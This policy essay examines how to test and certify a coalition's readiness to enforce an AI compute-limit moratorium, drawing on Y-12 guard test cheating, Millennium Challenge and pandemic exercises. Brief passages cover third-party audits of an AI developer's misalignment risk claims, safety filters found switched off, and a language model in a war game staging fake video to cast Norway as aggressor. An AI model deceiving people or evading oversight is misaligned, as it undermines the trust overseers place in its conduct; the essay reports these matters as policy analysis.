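The division would not prevent every dispute. In April 2026 students in Washington played the five recognised nuclear powers negotiating a treaty on AI in nuclear command systems. Erath (2026), in *Students Learn Valuable Diplomacy Lessons In Arms Control Simulation*, says the American team had instructions both to demand strict verification and to protect American industry from foreign inspectors. Verification was the hardest issue, and the students ran out of time. Several found their own government harder to negotiate with than the other teams. Real delegations would bring the same conflicting instructions to a joint exercise, and it would be better to discover them there.

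Rivals have given each other more intrusive access than this. Under the 1987 INF Treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah, according to AMC Insights (2026). Letting a rival inspect a data centre would be harder, because an inspector who can read its computers might learn something valuable, whereas the inspectors at Votkinsk mostly had to recognise the size and shape of a missile.

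Unofficial talks may be the easiest place to start. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says it has held 14 rounds of discussions on AI and security with the Brookings Institution in Washington since 2019. CNAS, the think tank that ran the Taiwan war games, recommends talking to adversaries about how to respond to AI incidents (CNAS, 2025). Scholars and retired officials could try out the scenario, remove its ambiguities and agree on pass marks without committing either government. They could not show how long a serving official in Beijing or Washington would take to answer, so the two governments would eventually have to send their night-duty staff.

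## Does passing an exercise predict performance in a real crisis?

Letting training resume only after a team stops the invented warehouse run within 36 hours assumes that the team would do about as well against a real violator. Nobody can check that assumption for AI limits yet. The closest evidence comes from guards, soldiers and health officials who took part in exercises before a real emergency, or whose exercises auditors later examined.

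### Guards who knew the plan

The Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, stores highly enriched uranium for the US nuclear weapons programme. On 26 June 2003 its guards faced four mock attacks. Computer simulations had predicted that they would decisively lose two, but they won all four, which made the site's manager suspicious. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) reports that two of the guards had watched the simulations of all four attacks the day before. The inspectors called the results "tainted" and advised against relying on them.

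The inspectors also interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors, several of whom described cheating that went back to the mid-1980s. They said guards had followed the mock attackers on their tours of the site before an exercise, parked trucks where they would provide cover, and taken the batteries out of their own laser gear. They also said managers had replaced weaker guards with their best ones. The inspectors found no documents to confirm this, and two employees denied passing on secrets, but the inspectors considered the testimony credible.

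The company that employed the guards also helped plan the tests, and its fee depended partly on its performance. A ministry under pressure to let AI training resume would have a similar reason to find out the date of the next surprise drill. The Y-12 manager noticed the problem only because he had a prediction to compare with the result. Organisers of an AI exercise could write down how long they expect each step to take, then investigate any step that goes much faster.

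On 28 July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences at Y-12 and reached the building that holds the uranium. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012) describes the guards' response. The alarms worked, but a camera covering the area had been broken for about six months. A second camera showed the intruders, but the officer operating it did not notice them. Guards who heard hammering on the wall assumed it came from maintenance workers. The first officer to arrive saw the activists only when they walked up to the patrol car to surrender.

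Y-12 had received good ratings since at least 2010, largely because federal officials relied on the contractors' self-assessments. In May 2012 government reviewers concluded that the site would very probably detect an intruder, but they had examined only the alarm system. A senior official suspected that frequent false alarms had made the guards complacent. A mock attack on a known date would not reveal complacency, but an AI agency could measure it without any exercise by recording how quickly its duty officers deal with ordinary false alarms.

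A month after the break-in, an inspector found a copy of a written test in a patrol car the night before guards were due to take it. According to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012), supervisors had shared the questions and answers as a training aid. They denied any intention to cheat, which the inspector general found hard to believe. The government had sent the test to the contractor for comment because its own officials often knew too little about the guards' work to check the questions. Organisers of an AI exercise might also lack the expertise to check their scenario, and could ask specialists from a non-participating country to do it.

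### A war game that one side had to win

In the summer of 2002 the US military held Millennium Challenge, a three-week exercise that combined a computer war game with live troops. It involved 13,500 service members and cost $250 million. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the opposing force, which resembled the military of Iran or Iraq. According to *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015), Van Riper struck first with missiles and speedboats full of explosives, and sank 19 American ships within about ten minutes.

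The organisers refloated the ships because real paratroopers and marines were waiting to practise a landing and were available for only 36 hours. But the controllers kept intervening, according to Van Riper's own account, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). They worked out how many ships the American side needed to continue, then ruled that the attack had destroyed only four, none of them a major warship. For a time, the rules let only the Americans start a fight at night. When the Americans lacked the strength to capture four islands, the controllers told the defenders of two of them to surrender.

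Van Riper gave up command after six days. Senior officers insisted that the exercise had validated every major concept. The official report by U.S. Joint Forces Command calls it the "most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date", but according to Zenko, the report also states that the controllers restricted the opposing force until "the end state was scripted".

Zenko also thinks most retellings rely too heavily on Van Riper's account. The American commander said he had learned a great deal from losing his fleet, and his team fought off later attacks. The National Security Archive (2024) says Van Riper's report prompted internal warnings about the military's vulnerability to low-tech warfare. So the opening attack was informative, even though the eventual American victory was worthless as evidence because the controllers would not have allowed a defeat.

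Organisers of an AI exercise will sometimes face the same choice. If the violator finishes the training run at hour 30, the organisers may want to restart the clock so that the banks can still practise freezing accounts. That would be sensible as long as the failure stays on the record and nobody counts the rest of the exercise as a pass.

### Exercises that predicted failure

In October 2016 British officials spent three days practising for a deadly flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus. They concluded that the country's capacity was "currently not sufficient" for a severe one, according to The Independent's *Government's 'fatal strategic flaws' in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths*. Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017), which followed nine months later, contained 22 detailed lessons but only suggested that the organisations concerned review them and decide whether to act.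 Peters reported from the COVID-19 public inquiry's hearings that local councils, which would have to carry out much of the response, did not see the lessons.

According to VaccineNation, the inquiry concluded in July 2024 that Britain had been "ill prepared" for COVID-19, even though many people had assumed it was among the best-prepared countries. The Independent reports a finding that the government had learned no lessons from Cygnus. NHS Providers (2024), which represents health service organisations, summarises this more mildly as a failure to learn fully. The milder version seems fairer, because officials did start work on several of the lessons.

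Cygnus also left out much of what happened in 2020, because British planners had concentrated on coping with a pandemic and given little thought to stopping its spread. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) criticises them for never assessing the side effects of measures such as a lockdown, which helped cause a 25% fall in economic output between February and April 2020. An AI exercise could also miss side effects. Officials who practise shutting down one warehouse learn little about the effects of halting a large cloud site that hospitals and banks depend on.

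The American counterpart, Crimson Contagion, ended in August 2019. Federal agencies, several states and hospitals responded to an imaginary flu from China that was expected to make 110 million Americans ill. The US health department's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (January 2020) lists legal powers and funding first among its findings. The Trump administration did little about many of the lessons, according to a New York Times account relayed by HuffPost. GAO's *Biodefense* (2021) reports that officials said COVID-19 arrived before they could act on them.

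That is a reasonable excuse for Crimson Contagion, but not for the previous decade. GAO counted 74 exercises on biological threats between 2009 and 2019 that involved more than one federal agency. It studied 19 reports on exercises and real outbreaks and found the same weaknesses throughout the period, especially in coordinating the response and sharing information. The agencies did not routinely look at the results together, and for some exercises, nobody had written a report or nobody could find it. The National Academies add that worries about liability and politics discourage frank reports.

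Some exercises lead to change. In the 1997 exercise Eligible Receiver, a National Security Agency team attacked the US military's computer networks. According to the National Security Archive, the exercise led directly to the creation of the organisation that eventually became US Cyber Command.

The COVID-19 inquiry wants governments to publish findings within three months of an exercise and an action plan within six, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*. This would be too slow for a compute limit, because computing needs fall threefold a year and a 29-day training run would take about 17 days by the time the plan appeared.

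Cygnus and Crimson Contagion both pointed to weaknesses that the pandemic then exposed, which suggests that bad results are credible. But these two exercises are famous because a pandemic followed, and nobody seems to have counted the exercises that went badly before a successful response to a real emergency.

### Readiness scores and COVID-19 deaths

Health researchers have more evidence, because they had scored almost every country shortly before the Covid-19 pandemic. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked 195 countries by their capacity to prevent and handle outbreaks. The United States came first with 83.5 points out of 100 and Britain second with 77.9, but both then had more deaths per person than many countries with much lower scores. The researchers had worked mostly from public documents, so a country could earn points for having a law or a plan whether or not it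 worked. A checklist for standing authority has the same limitation.

Several early studies found that the Global Health Security Index had been of little use. Abbey and colleagues (2020) found that it did not predict rich countries' responses to the pandemic. A much larger study in *The Lancet*, by the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022), covered 177 countries and found no meaningful link between readiness scores and rates of infection or death. Infections were lower where people trusted their government and one another.

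Comparisons of this kind can easily mislead. Suppose a virus kills 1% of infected people in a rich country with many old people and 0.2% in a poor country with a young population, and the poor country records one in four of its deaths from the virus. If the same share of each population is infected, the rich country's recorded death rate will be 20 times higher. Rich countries tend to have high readiness scores, so preparation would look harmful even if it saved lives.

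Ledesma and colleagues (2023) tried to correct for both problems by using excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal years) and adjusting for age. After these corrections, countries with higher scores did better on average. Some of these researchers had helped produce the index, which is a reason for caution, but the corrections make sense regardless. The Lancet study had also adjusted for age but looked at different outcomes, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

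The United States is an exception even to the favourable result. Nuzzo and Ledesma, two of the same researchers, later published *Why Did the Best Prepared Country in the World Fare So Poorly during COVID?* A score that predicts outcomes well on average across nearly 200 countries can still be badly wrong about one of them. Such an error would matter more for AI, because enforcing a compute limit would depend mostly on two countries.

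### How many passes would be enough?

Engineers have a standard way to turn a series of successful tests into a claim about reliability. Suppose that a response works with probability p and that each drill is an independent trial, like another toss of the same coin. The chance of passing n drills in a row is then pⁿ. To claim 90% reliability with 95% confidence, a team needs so many passes that a team with exactly 90% reliability would achieve them at most 5% of the time:

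0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 ≈ 28.4

The team therefore needs to pass 29 drills without a failure. The table shows how many drills other claims require with no failures and with one failure.

| Reliability claimed, at 95% confidence | Drills needed with no failure | Drills needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |

At 95% confidence, a single pass shows only that the response works at least 5% of the time. Three passes in a row raise that minimum to 37%.

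Only drills with a genuine violation count towards these numbers. Testing restraint would require half of all drills to be false alarms, so the team would need about 58 drills to show 90% reliability both at responding to violations and at holding back when there are none. Money might not be the main obstacle. A mock attack at Y-12 cost between 50,000 and 85,000 dollars in 2003, so 29 of them would have cost at most 2.5 million dollars. A live drill at a data centre would probably cost more, but governments could afford it.

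Finding the time is harder, because at one drill a month the 29th would come 28 months after the first. At the same threefold yearly fall, the 29-day run would by then take just over two days, so the early passes would have been on a much easier task.

The calculation also assumes that the drills are independent, but they would not be. For example, they might all use the same draft order. If the retired judges overlooked a legal flaw in it, the team could lose every real case even after passing every drill.

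A violator who adapts causes a more serious problem. Suppose there are 100 ways to evade the response and officials can defeat 99 of them. If the organisers draw one at random for each of 29 drills, there is a 75% chance that they never draw the one that works. The officials would then have a perfect record and could claim 90% reliability, but their reliability would be zero against a violator who discovered the gap and used it every time. Van Riper won his opening battle by looking for such a gap.

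Reporting how much effort skilled opponents needed to find a way through would therefore be more informative. Organisers could give several opposing teams a month each and pay them for every method that succeeds. If every team failed, the result would still not give a percentage, but it would be better evidence of how enforcement would perform against a determined violator than 29 routine drills.

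Repeating a game many times against an AI opponent would add less evidence than the number of games suggests. In the Arctic war game run by the National Security Institute, an ordinary version of ChatGPT with special instructions played Russia. Its moves were coherent, and some divided the allies. When Norway tried to inspect a disputed drilling platform, ChatGPT sent armed coast guard ships, protested at the UN and staged video footage to make Norway look like the aggressor.

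Four outside experts on Russia found ChatGPT 4.0, which played Russia, too rational. It never made a nuclear threat, and it raised the pressure in small, steady steps whatever NATO did. This is probably partly because its instructions penalised escalation. It also made factual mistakes, such as offering Poland better terms on liquefied gas that Russia does not sell there. The models of December 2026 are far more advanced and would probably make fewer such mistakes. The main difficulty would remain, because nobody knows what Russia would really have done. Also, a thousand games against one model with the same instructions would test officials against only one opponent's pattern of play.

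### Would leaders use what they had practised?

Passing an exercise is much weaker evidence that officials are willing to enforce the rules than that they are able to. A player who shuts down an invented company loses nothing, whereas a real minister might face a falling stock market, angry customers and retaliation from another government.

Researchers have occasionally compared simulated decisions with real ones. Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, described six real conflicts to several groups and asked them to predict what the parties had decided. People who only thought about the problem were right 28% of the time, and game theorists 37%. When other participants acted out the roles, their decisions matched the real ones 64% of the time. So role-play has some predictive value, even with players who risk nothing. But the simulated decisions were still wrong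 more than a third of the time, even though participants chose from only a few listed outcomes.

Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, studied records of American war games from the Cold War and found that the officials who played them were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, which matches how leaders actually behaved. This suggests that games can predict restraint. But enforcement requires leaders to take a step with serious drawbacks, and a player's reluctance to start a nuclear war is little evidence of whether leaders would take it.

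Leaders may also disregard an exercise they took part in. In September 1964 senior American officials played Sigma II, a war game about Vietnam. It suggested that bombing North Vietnam would not end its support for the war in the South. The United States began a sustained bombing campaign six months later.

The pandemic showed how hesitation can waste the capacity a country has. In its second report, the COVID-19 inquiry found that the British governments' response was "too little, too late", according to NEN's *COVID verdict*. The inquiry's chair thinks better preparation would have avoided some of the damage. Even with better preparation, ministers would have had to order an unpopular measure while the evidence was uncertain.

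A government's conduct in smaller real cases is probably better evidence of its willingness to enforce AI limits than anything it does in a drill. An agency that has fined a politically connected company for late registration has already accepted some political risk. A temporary halt that takes effect by default, like a snapback, would depend less on leaders' courage, but they could still cancel it under pressure, and a drill would not reveal whether they would.

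### Finding faults and proving soundness

Defenders of exercises can accept nearly all of this evidence and reply that exercises are for finding faults and shouldn't be expected to prove that a system is sound. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra similarly observed in 1970 that software testing can reveal errors but never show that none are left.

The arithmetic supports this defence. If a fault, such as a deputy who has no authority to sign, causes trouble in one drill out of five, ten drills have an 89% chance of exposing it. But passing ten drills in a row shows with 95% confidence only that a team is at least 74% reliable. Ten drills are therefore quite good at finding a common fault but poor at showing that the whole response works.

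The defence is less helpful to someone deciding whether training may resume, because a list of repaired faults doesn't show how many remain. Organisers could estimate that number by planting faults, as in the sanctions entry with the outdated company name. Suppose they plant ten, and participants find eight of them along with 12 real faults that nobody knew about. If they found the same share of both kinds, there were 15 real faults to begin with, and three are still hidden.

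Software engineers have used this method for decades, but the estimate is right only if the planted faults are as hard to find as the real ones. Organisers can plant only faults they have thought of, and participants may well think of the same ones, so the true number of hidden faults is probably higher than the estimate.

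## Who would certify readiness, and should resumption depend on it?

A president needs more than an estimate that three faults remain hidden to decide whether to let training resume. Somebody has to review the drill times, the legal opinions and the list of faults, and declare whether the coalition has shown that it can enforce the limit. This certifier should be independent of the officials it judges. It also needs access to secrets such as draft sanctions lists, the skill to follow arguments about both chips and law, and enough legitimacy that other governments accept its word. No existing body meets all four requirements.

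### Governments that certify themselves

Self-certification is quick and reveals nothing to rivals, because a government already knows its own secrets. But it also lets the government report whichever result it prefers.

The Pressler Amendment, a US law of 1985, barred most aid and arms sales to Pakistan unless the president certified each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that American aid would significantly reduce the risk of its acquiring one. The law concerned another country's programme, but it resembled self-certification because the president's own policy depended on the fact he was judging. Pakistan was the main supply route to the Afghan fighters the United States was arming against the Soviet army. Presidents Reagan and George H. W. Bush certified every year through 1989, even as American intelligence reported that Pakistan was getting close to a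 bomb. They interpreted "possess" to exclude a country that had made the parts of a bomb but had not assembled them.

In October 1990 Bush did not certify, so most aid stopped and the United States held back F-16 fighters that Pakistan had already paid for. Pakistan's programme had advanced by then, but the last Soviet troops had also left Afghanistan 20 months earlier, and it is hard to say which change mattered more to his decision.

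A president can also withhold a certificate for political reasons. A 2015 law on the Iran nuclear deal required the president to certify every 90 days that Iran was carrying out the deal and that suspending sanctions was proportionate to what Iran had done. In October 2017 President Trump declined to certify the second point, while IAEA inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits.

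So two presidents could pass a country that was nearly a nuclear power because the question was narrow, and another could fail a country that was meeting its technical obligations because the question was broad. Better wording would not fully solve this. Publishing the measurements would help more, because outsiders could then compare the verdict with the facts, such as that the halt order took ten hours and the chips stopped at hour 22.

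Organisations sometimes report their own failures. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. But the filters were off for those chats for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, and a review of written policies alone could have missed the problem.

### Rivals that certify each other

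Governments have mostly preferred to check each other's weapons themselves. Two teams studied 31 arms control agreements at a research event held by Uppsala University in April 2026. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, counted 99 verification mechanisms in those agreements. In bilateral agreements, the parties inspected each other under 58 of the 61 mechanisms. In multilateral agreements, they did so under 53% of the mechanisms, while a body created by the treaty handled 26% and an outside body 21%.

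Bilateral checks also tend to be more thorough. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as the depth of inspectors' access and whether inspections are automatic. START I (59) and the later New START (57) scored highest, while the Biological Weapons Convention, which has almost 190 parties, scored 19. Wan and colleagues think Washington and Moscow agreed to strict checks because each had the same reasons and the same ability to demand them. The United States and China are in a roughly similar position on AI. However, the scores depend on weights the team chose, and they measure what a treaty provides for rather than whether its checks caught violations.

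New START also shows that a rival's verdict may achieve little. In January 2023 the US State Department reported that it could not certify Russia's compliance, mainly because Russia was refusing inspections. Russia suspended the treaty three weeks later.

A readiness test would require more than those inspections did. American evaluators in Beijing would learn how China stops a training run, and could use that knowledge to help an ally evade the procedure. They might fail China to hold it back. They might also be too lenient, because two governments that both want to resume training could easily agree that each will pass the other. Other countries would bear much of the risk without having had a say.

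### An international technical body

On 16 January 2016 the IAEA reported that Iran had completed the first steps of its nuclear deal, which included removing about two thirds of its installed centrifuges and filling a reactor core with concrete. UN, American and European sanctions relief took effect the same day. This is probably the closest international precedent for relaxing a restriction based on a technical body's finding. It worked smoothly partly because the inspectors only had to check physical facts on a list the governments had already negotiated, not judge how well Iranian officials would perform in a crisis.

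International bodies seem to play a larger part when one country suspects another. According to Chennery and colleagues, institutions carry out 9 of the 13 challenge verifications in the 31 agreements, although they run only 21% of all mechanisms. If that is about 21 of the 99 mechanisms, then 9 of the 21 run by institutions are challenge verifications, compared with 4 of the 78 run by the parties themselves. They conclude that an institution's credibility matters in adversarial cases. That may be right, but thirteen cases are few, and institutions appear mostly in multilateral treaties, which may include challenge inspections for other reasons. The Chemical Weapons Convention also shows that having the right to challenge is different from using it.

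The technical body in MIRI's draft agreement would be well placed to certify readiness, since its staff would already know the sites and the chips. But the Executive Council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could suppress an unwelcome result unless the body had the right to publish it without a vote.

### Peer reviewers

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets international rules against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons proliferation. Rietbroek (2022) describes its evaluations as peer reviews by government experts. These evaluations end in a public report, whereas a country can keep the IAEA's reviews of its emergency arrangements confidential.

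Each review separately rates a country's technical compliance, meaning whether it has the required laws and institutions, and its effectiveness, meaning whether they produce results such as frozen accounts and convictions. FATF (2022) compared the two ratings for 120 countries and territories. It found that 76% had satisfactory technical compliance with its 40 recommendations, up from 36% in 2012. But only 10% supervised banks and other businesses effectively, and 97% had low or moderate effectiveness ratings for prevention in the private sector. About half had adequate rules for finding out who really owns a company, but only 9% applied them well. FATF criticizes many countries for taking a "tick box" approach to passing laws.

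The reviewers also examine how countries apply UN sanctions lists. They ask how long a new UN listing takes to gain domestic legal force, whether banks understand their duties and whether officials can find assets that a front company holds for a listed person. FATF wants each listing in force "without delay", ideally within hours. In a sample of 59 countries, only 34% achieved this for listings related to weapons of mass destruction. For their wider efforts to prevent the financing of such weapons, 52% of FATF's own members and 82% of the countries in its regional bodies had low or moderate ratings.

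The same gap between law and practice would probably appear in enforcing a compute limit. A certifier who read only statutes and draft orders might pass three quarters of governments, even though most of those would fail a timed drill. FATF's separate ratings for technical compliance and effectiveness are therefore worth copying, but only the effectiveness rating should count towards resumption.

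Peer review can also be tough on powerful countries. FATF reviews gave the United States the lowest of four effectiveness grades for company ownership in 2016, and gave China the lowest for proliferation sanctions in 2019. But FATF's schedule would be too slow for a coalition enforcing a compute limit, which would need results within weeks. Under the procedures FATF adopted in 2022, reviews come about every six years and countries have three years to deal with the main recommendations. Reviewers may also be lenient because they know their own governments will be reviewed too.

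### Independent auditors

Auditors from outside government already examine AI companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (unintended goals). Anthropic had rated this risk "very low" in February 2026 and raised the rating to "low" in August.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but disagreed with Anthropic's reasons. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models not yet being capable enough to do such harm, and less to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

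This distinction would matter just as much for enforcement. A coalition with officials who act slowly might pass a drill only because training runs still take a month, and a certificate that contained only the verdict would not show this.

An evaluator's access and publication rights matter too. For the October review, METR had only Anthropic's report to work from, and the company could veto publication or redact any part, though it did neither. Anthropic then gave six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team and gave up its veto over their findings, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026). In November METR published two documents based on this greater access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed an early warning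 threshold. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. METR could disclose the redactions and describe the missing material in general terms.

The auditors learned more, but readers had to take more on trust. A readiness certifier would face the same trade-off with information about intelligence sources and sanctions targets.

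Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic to check it. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It refuses cash from these companies but accepts free use of their models. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges also suspects that money from Anthropic's investors reaches METR through other organisations, but admits he cannot prove the link. His best argument is that Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR whenever it likes, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its regulator.

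METR criticized Anthropic's reasoning, which is some evidence against the charge that METR is too friendly to the company. But METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion, so nobody has yet seen what happens when such an auditor says the risk is too high. If governments used private auditors to certify readiness, they should appoint the auditors for a fixed term and pay them from a fund that no single government controls.

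### Combining the certifiers

The ratings below are judgements based on these precedents.

| Certifier | Independence | Access to secrets | Technical skill | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each government for itself | Low | Full | Varies by agency | Low abroad |
| The parties for one another | Medium, since each has its own motives | Limited to what the other side shows | High in the leading countries | High between the parties, low elsewhere |
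| International technical body | High, if no party can block its findings | Medium | High on chips, if it can recruit | High |
| Peer reviewers | Medium | Medium | High on law and finance | Fairly high |
| Independent auditors | Depends on who pays and who can dismiss them | Depends on the contract | High on AI, low on sanctions | Low without a public mandate |

An international body would be the best single certifier, but it would take years to build. Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with bilateral oversight of AI laboratories by governments while preparing an international inspectorate. Certification could follow a similar path. For the first test, the United States and China could appoint a joint panel with several members from other countries. Each government would submit a self-assessment, technical auditors would time the shutdown at the data centres, and peer reviewers would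 check the legal orders and the sanctions.

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) recommends that a panel trusted by both sides test how well monitoring works, which is a related task. The panel would protect sensitive methods but publish its conclusions and how uncertain they are. He would also have the testers agree beforehand on the kind of cheating they are testing against, disclose their funding and let others repeat the work. The same arrangements would suit a readiness panel. Daley concedes that such a panel would still fail if either side distrusted how it handled secrets.

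### Finke's four criteria

Governments would have to decide what a readiness certificate is for, whoever issues it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys the conditions under which an agreement might relax its limits. Finke looked at earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found that none set out criteria for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. They mostly regulate how a country can leave early.

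Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria. *Accuracy* means a condition reflects whether the risks have fallen, even when people try to manipulate it. *Verifiability* means everyone can tell, from evidence all parties trust, when the condition has been met. *Preservation of sovereignty* means countries keep enough freedom, including a plausible way out. *Precedent* means similar conditions have worked before. He ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent.

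Finke's list does not include enforcement readiness. The closest item is a suggestion that each country submit a report on its contingency plans for advanced AI. The last row of the table applies his criteria to readiness as an illustration, and the other ratings are his.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
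| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety research and social preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Enforcement readiness (illustration) | Low on its own | High for drill times, low for willingness | Medium | Low to medium |

Readiness alone is a poor measure of risk, because a coalition that can stop any unlawful run within a day may still permit a lawful one that ends in disaster. But it covers developers who refuse to use safe methods, which safety research leaves out. Readiness does better on verifiability, since a signed order shows when it was issued. It would impose on sovereignty by requiring governments to let outsiders watch their officials at work, which many would dislike, though they would keep their right to leave. The reactor licences after Three Mile Island are a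 precedent, but a domestic one, and the company at Shoreham could not withdraw from American law.

Finke ranks accuracy first, which implies that readiness should never be the only condition for resumption. His ranking leaves open whether readiness should be a necessary condition.

### Binding condition, one factor, or neither

The main argument for a binding condition is that non-binding commitments tend to give way under commercial pressure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's latest safety policy abandoned its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He may well be right that a single company cannot wait while its rivals continue, but that is a reason to put the condition in an agreement that covers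 the rivals too. A government that wanted to skip the test would then have to break or leave the agreement openly.

Others might treat readiness as one factor among several. Drill results are uncertain evidence, so it seems arbitrary to hold back an industry because banks froze 88% of a fictional company's money instead of 90%. Delay also postpones medical and economic benefits. If safety research had gone extremely well, leaders might reasonably accept somewhat weaker enforcement. But leaders who want to resume can nearly always find another factor that outweighs an inconvenient result. The pandemic exercises had no formal consequences, and governments left many of the faults unfixed.

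The case for leaving readiness out of the conditions for resumption is stronger than it may appear. Every additional condition gives somebody another way to block resumption. Passing a readiness test might also reassure people more than it should. And if enforcement has to work from the first day of a moratorium, it is arguably a permanent obligation rather than a condition for ending the moratorium.

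Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, go further and reject any agreement. They expect American law to enforce the rules in the United States while China's leaders make sure nobody obeys them in China. A readiness test could make that imbalance worse, since American lawyers would argue over the test in public and Chinese officials might stage it. But if Dodge and Hochberg are right, governments should not have agreed to a moratorium at all. Once a moratorium exists, dropping the test would leave governments knowing even less about whether the other side can or will enforce the rules.

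A sensible compromise would make three requirements binding and treat the other results as evidence. Training should not resume unless an official has the legal power to halt a run, the coalition stops the chips within the time limit in a surprise drill, and it lifts a mistaken halt promptly. Political leaders would receive the other results, such as the share of money frozen and the quality of communication, along with the evidence about safety.

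### A party that fails on purpose

Finke warns that some people would try to satisfy a condition without reducing the risk, while others might try to keep the limits in place after they became unnecessary. A country that wanted the halt to last, whether to catch up or to preserve its lead, could fail a drill by having a minister sign a day late.

Requiring every member to pass before training resumes would make it easy for one member to delay resumption in bad faith. It would also cause delays even if every member acted in good faith. If ten members each had a 90% chance of passing, and their results were independent, all ten would pass only about 35% of the time.

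It would be better to test the coalition's ability to stop a violation and make part of the permission depend on each country's own result. Countries that passed could host training under the new limit, while a country that failed would stay under the old one until it passed. A government that failed on purpose would then mostly hold back its own developers. The coalition would still have to manage without that government's help, as it would if the government stayed away from the exercise.

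This remedy works less well for the two leading powers. If China passed and the United States failed, the US government would be unlikely to accept Chinese companies moving ahead for long. It might leave the agreement or press the certifier to change the result. The two countries may have to resume together and accept that each can delay the other. Organisers could at least look for signs of deliberate failure. For example, if a country's duty officers answer the monthly alerts within ten minutes but take nine hours in the formal test, the certifier should ask why and publish the answer.

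Finke's proposed agreement would also guard against endless delay by ending after five years, unless the parties agreed on conditions for relaxing it or extended it for another two years. Nobody could then prolong the halt indefinitely just by failing readiness tests. But the deadline would also favor those who want no conditions, since they would only have to wait, and developers could spend the last year buying chips.

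### Pressure to issue a pass

The opposite danger, that readiness is certified too early, is probably greater, because more money would depend on resumption than on delay. Schedule pressure had already weakened safety practices by the time the Energy Department reopened its waste repository in New Mexico. The owners of idle data centres would exert far more pressure to resume.

Pressure on the certifier can remove most of a test's value. Suppose a coalition is equally likely to be ready or unready, and an honest certifier passes 90% of ready coalitions and 30% of unready ones. A pass then raises the probability of readiness from 50% to 75%. If pressure leads the certifier to pass 80% of unready coalitions instead of 30%, a pass raises the probability only to 53%, and the coalition learns almost nothing from months of drills.

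Nobody can remove this pressure completely, but governments can make it harder to apply. They could pay for several tests in advance, choose evaluators by lot from an approved list, and bar them from working for AI companies for some years afterwards. They could also give political leaders a lawful way to resume despite a poor result on the lesser requirements, as long as they explain the decision publicly. Leaders who can take responsibility for resuming have less reason to corrupt the certifier.

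### A great power that refuses to submit

Drills are a much better test of ability than of willingness, so a readiness certificate should state that it does not show whether the United States or China would accept enforcement against its own project.

A binding condition can't force a great power to comply either. Finke's agreement would let a country withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events. He chose that period partly because the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre so far is around four months. A site with 100,000 chips could complete four of the 29-day runs in that time, so the other parties would need to keep monitoring until the notice expired.

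The parties could still ask for evidence that requires a government to give something up. It might let rivals withhold approval from its chips, place new data centres where others could reach them, or stop a real domestic training run when inspectors raised a reasonable doubt. If it refused all of these, good performance in the drills should count for little, and the other parties would be wise not to raise the limit.

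### Rules to settle at the start

The parties should fix the pass marks when the moratorium begins, before anyone knows who will benefit. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, and opponents of an agreement can always demand more certainty. An AI coalition could have the same argument over whether the halt must be complete within 24 hours or 20.

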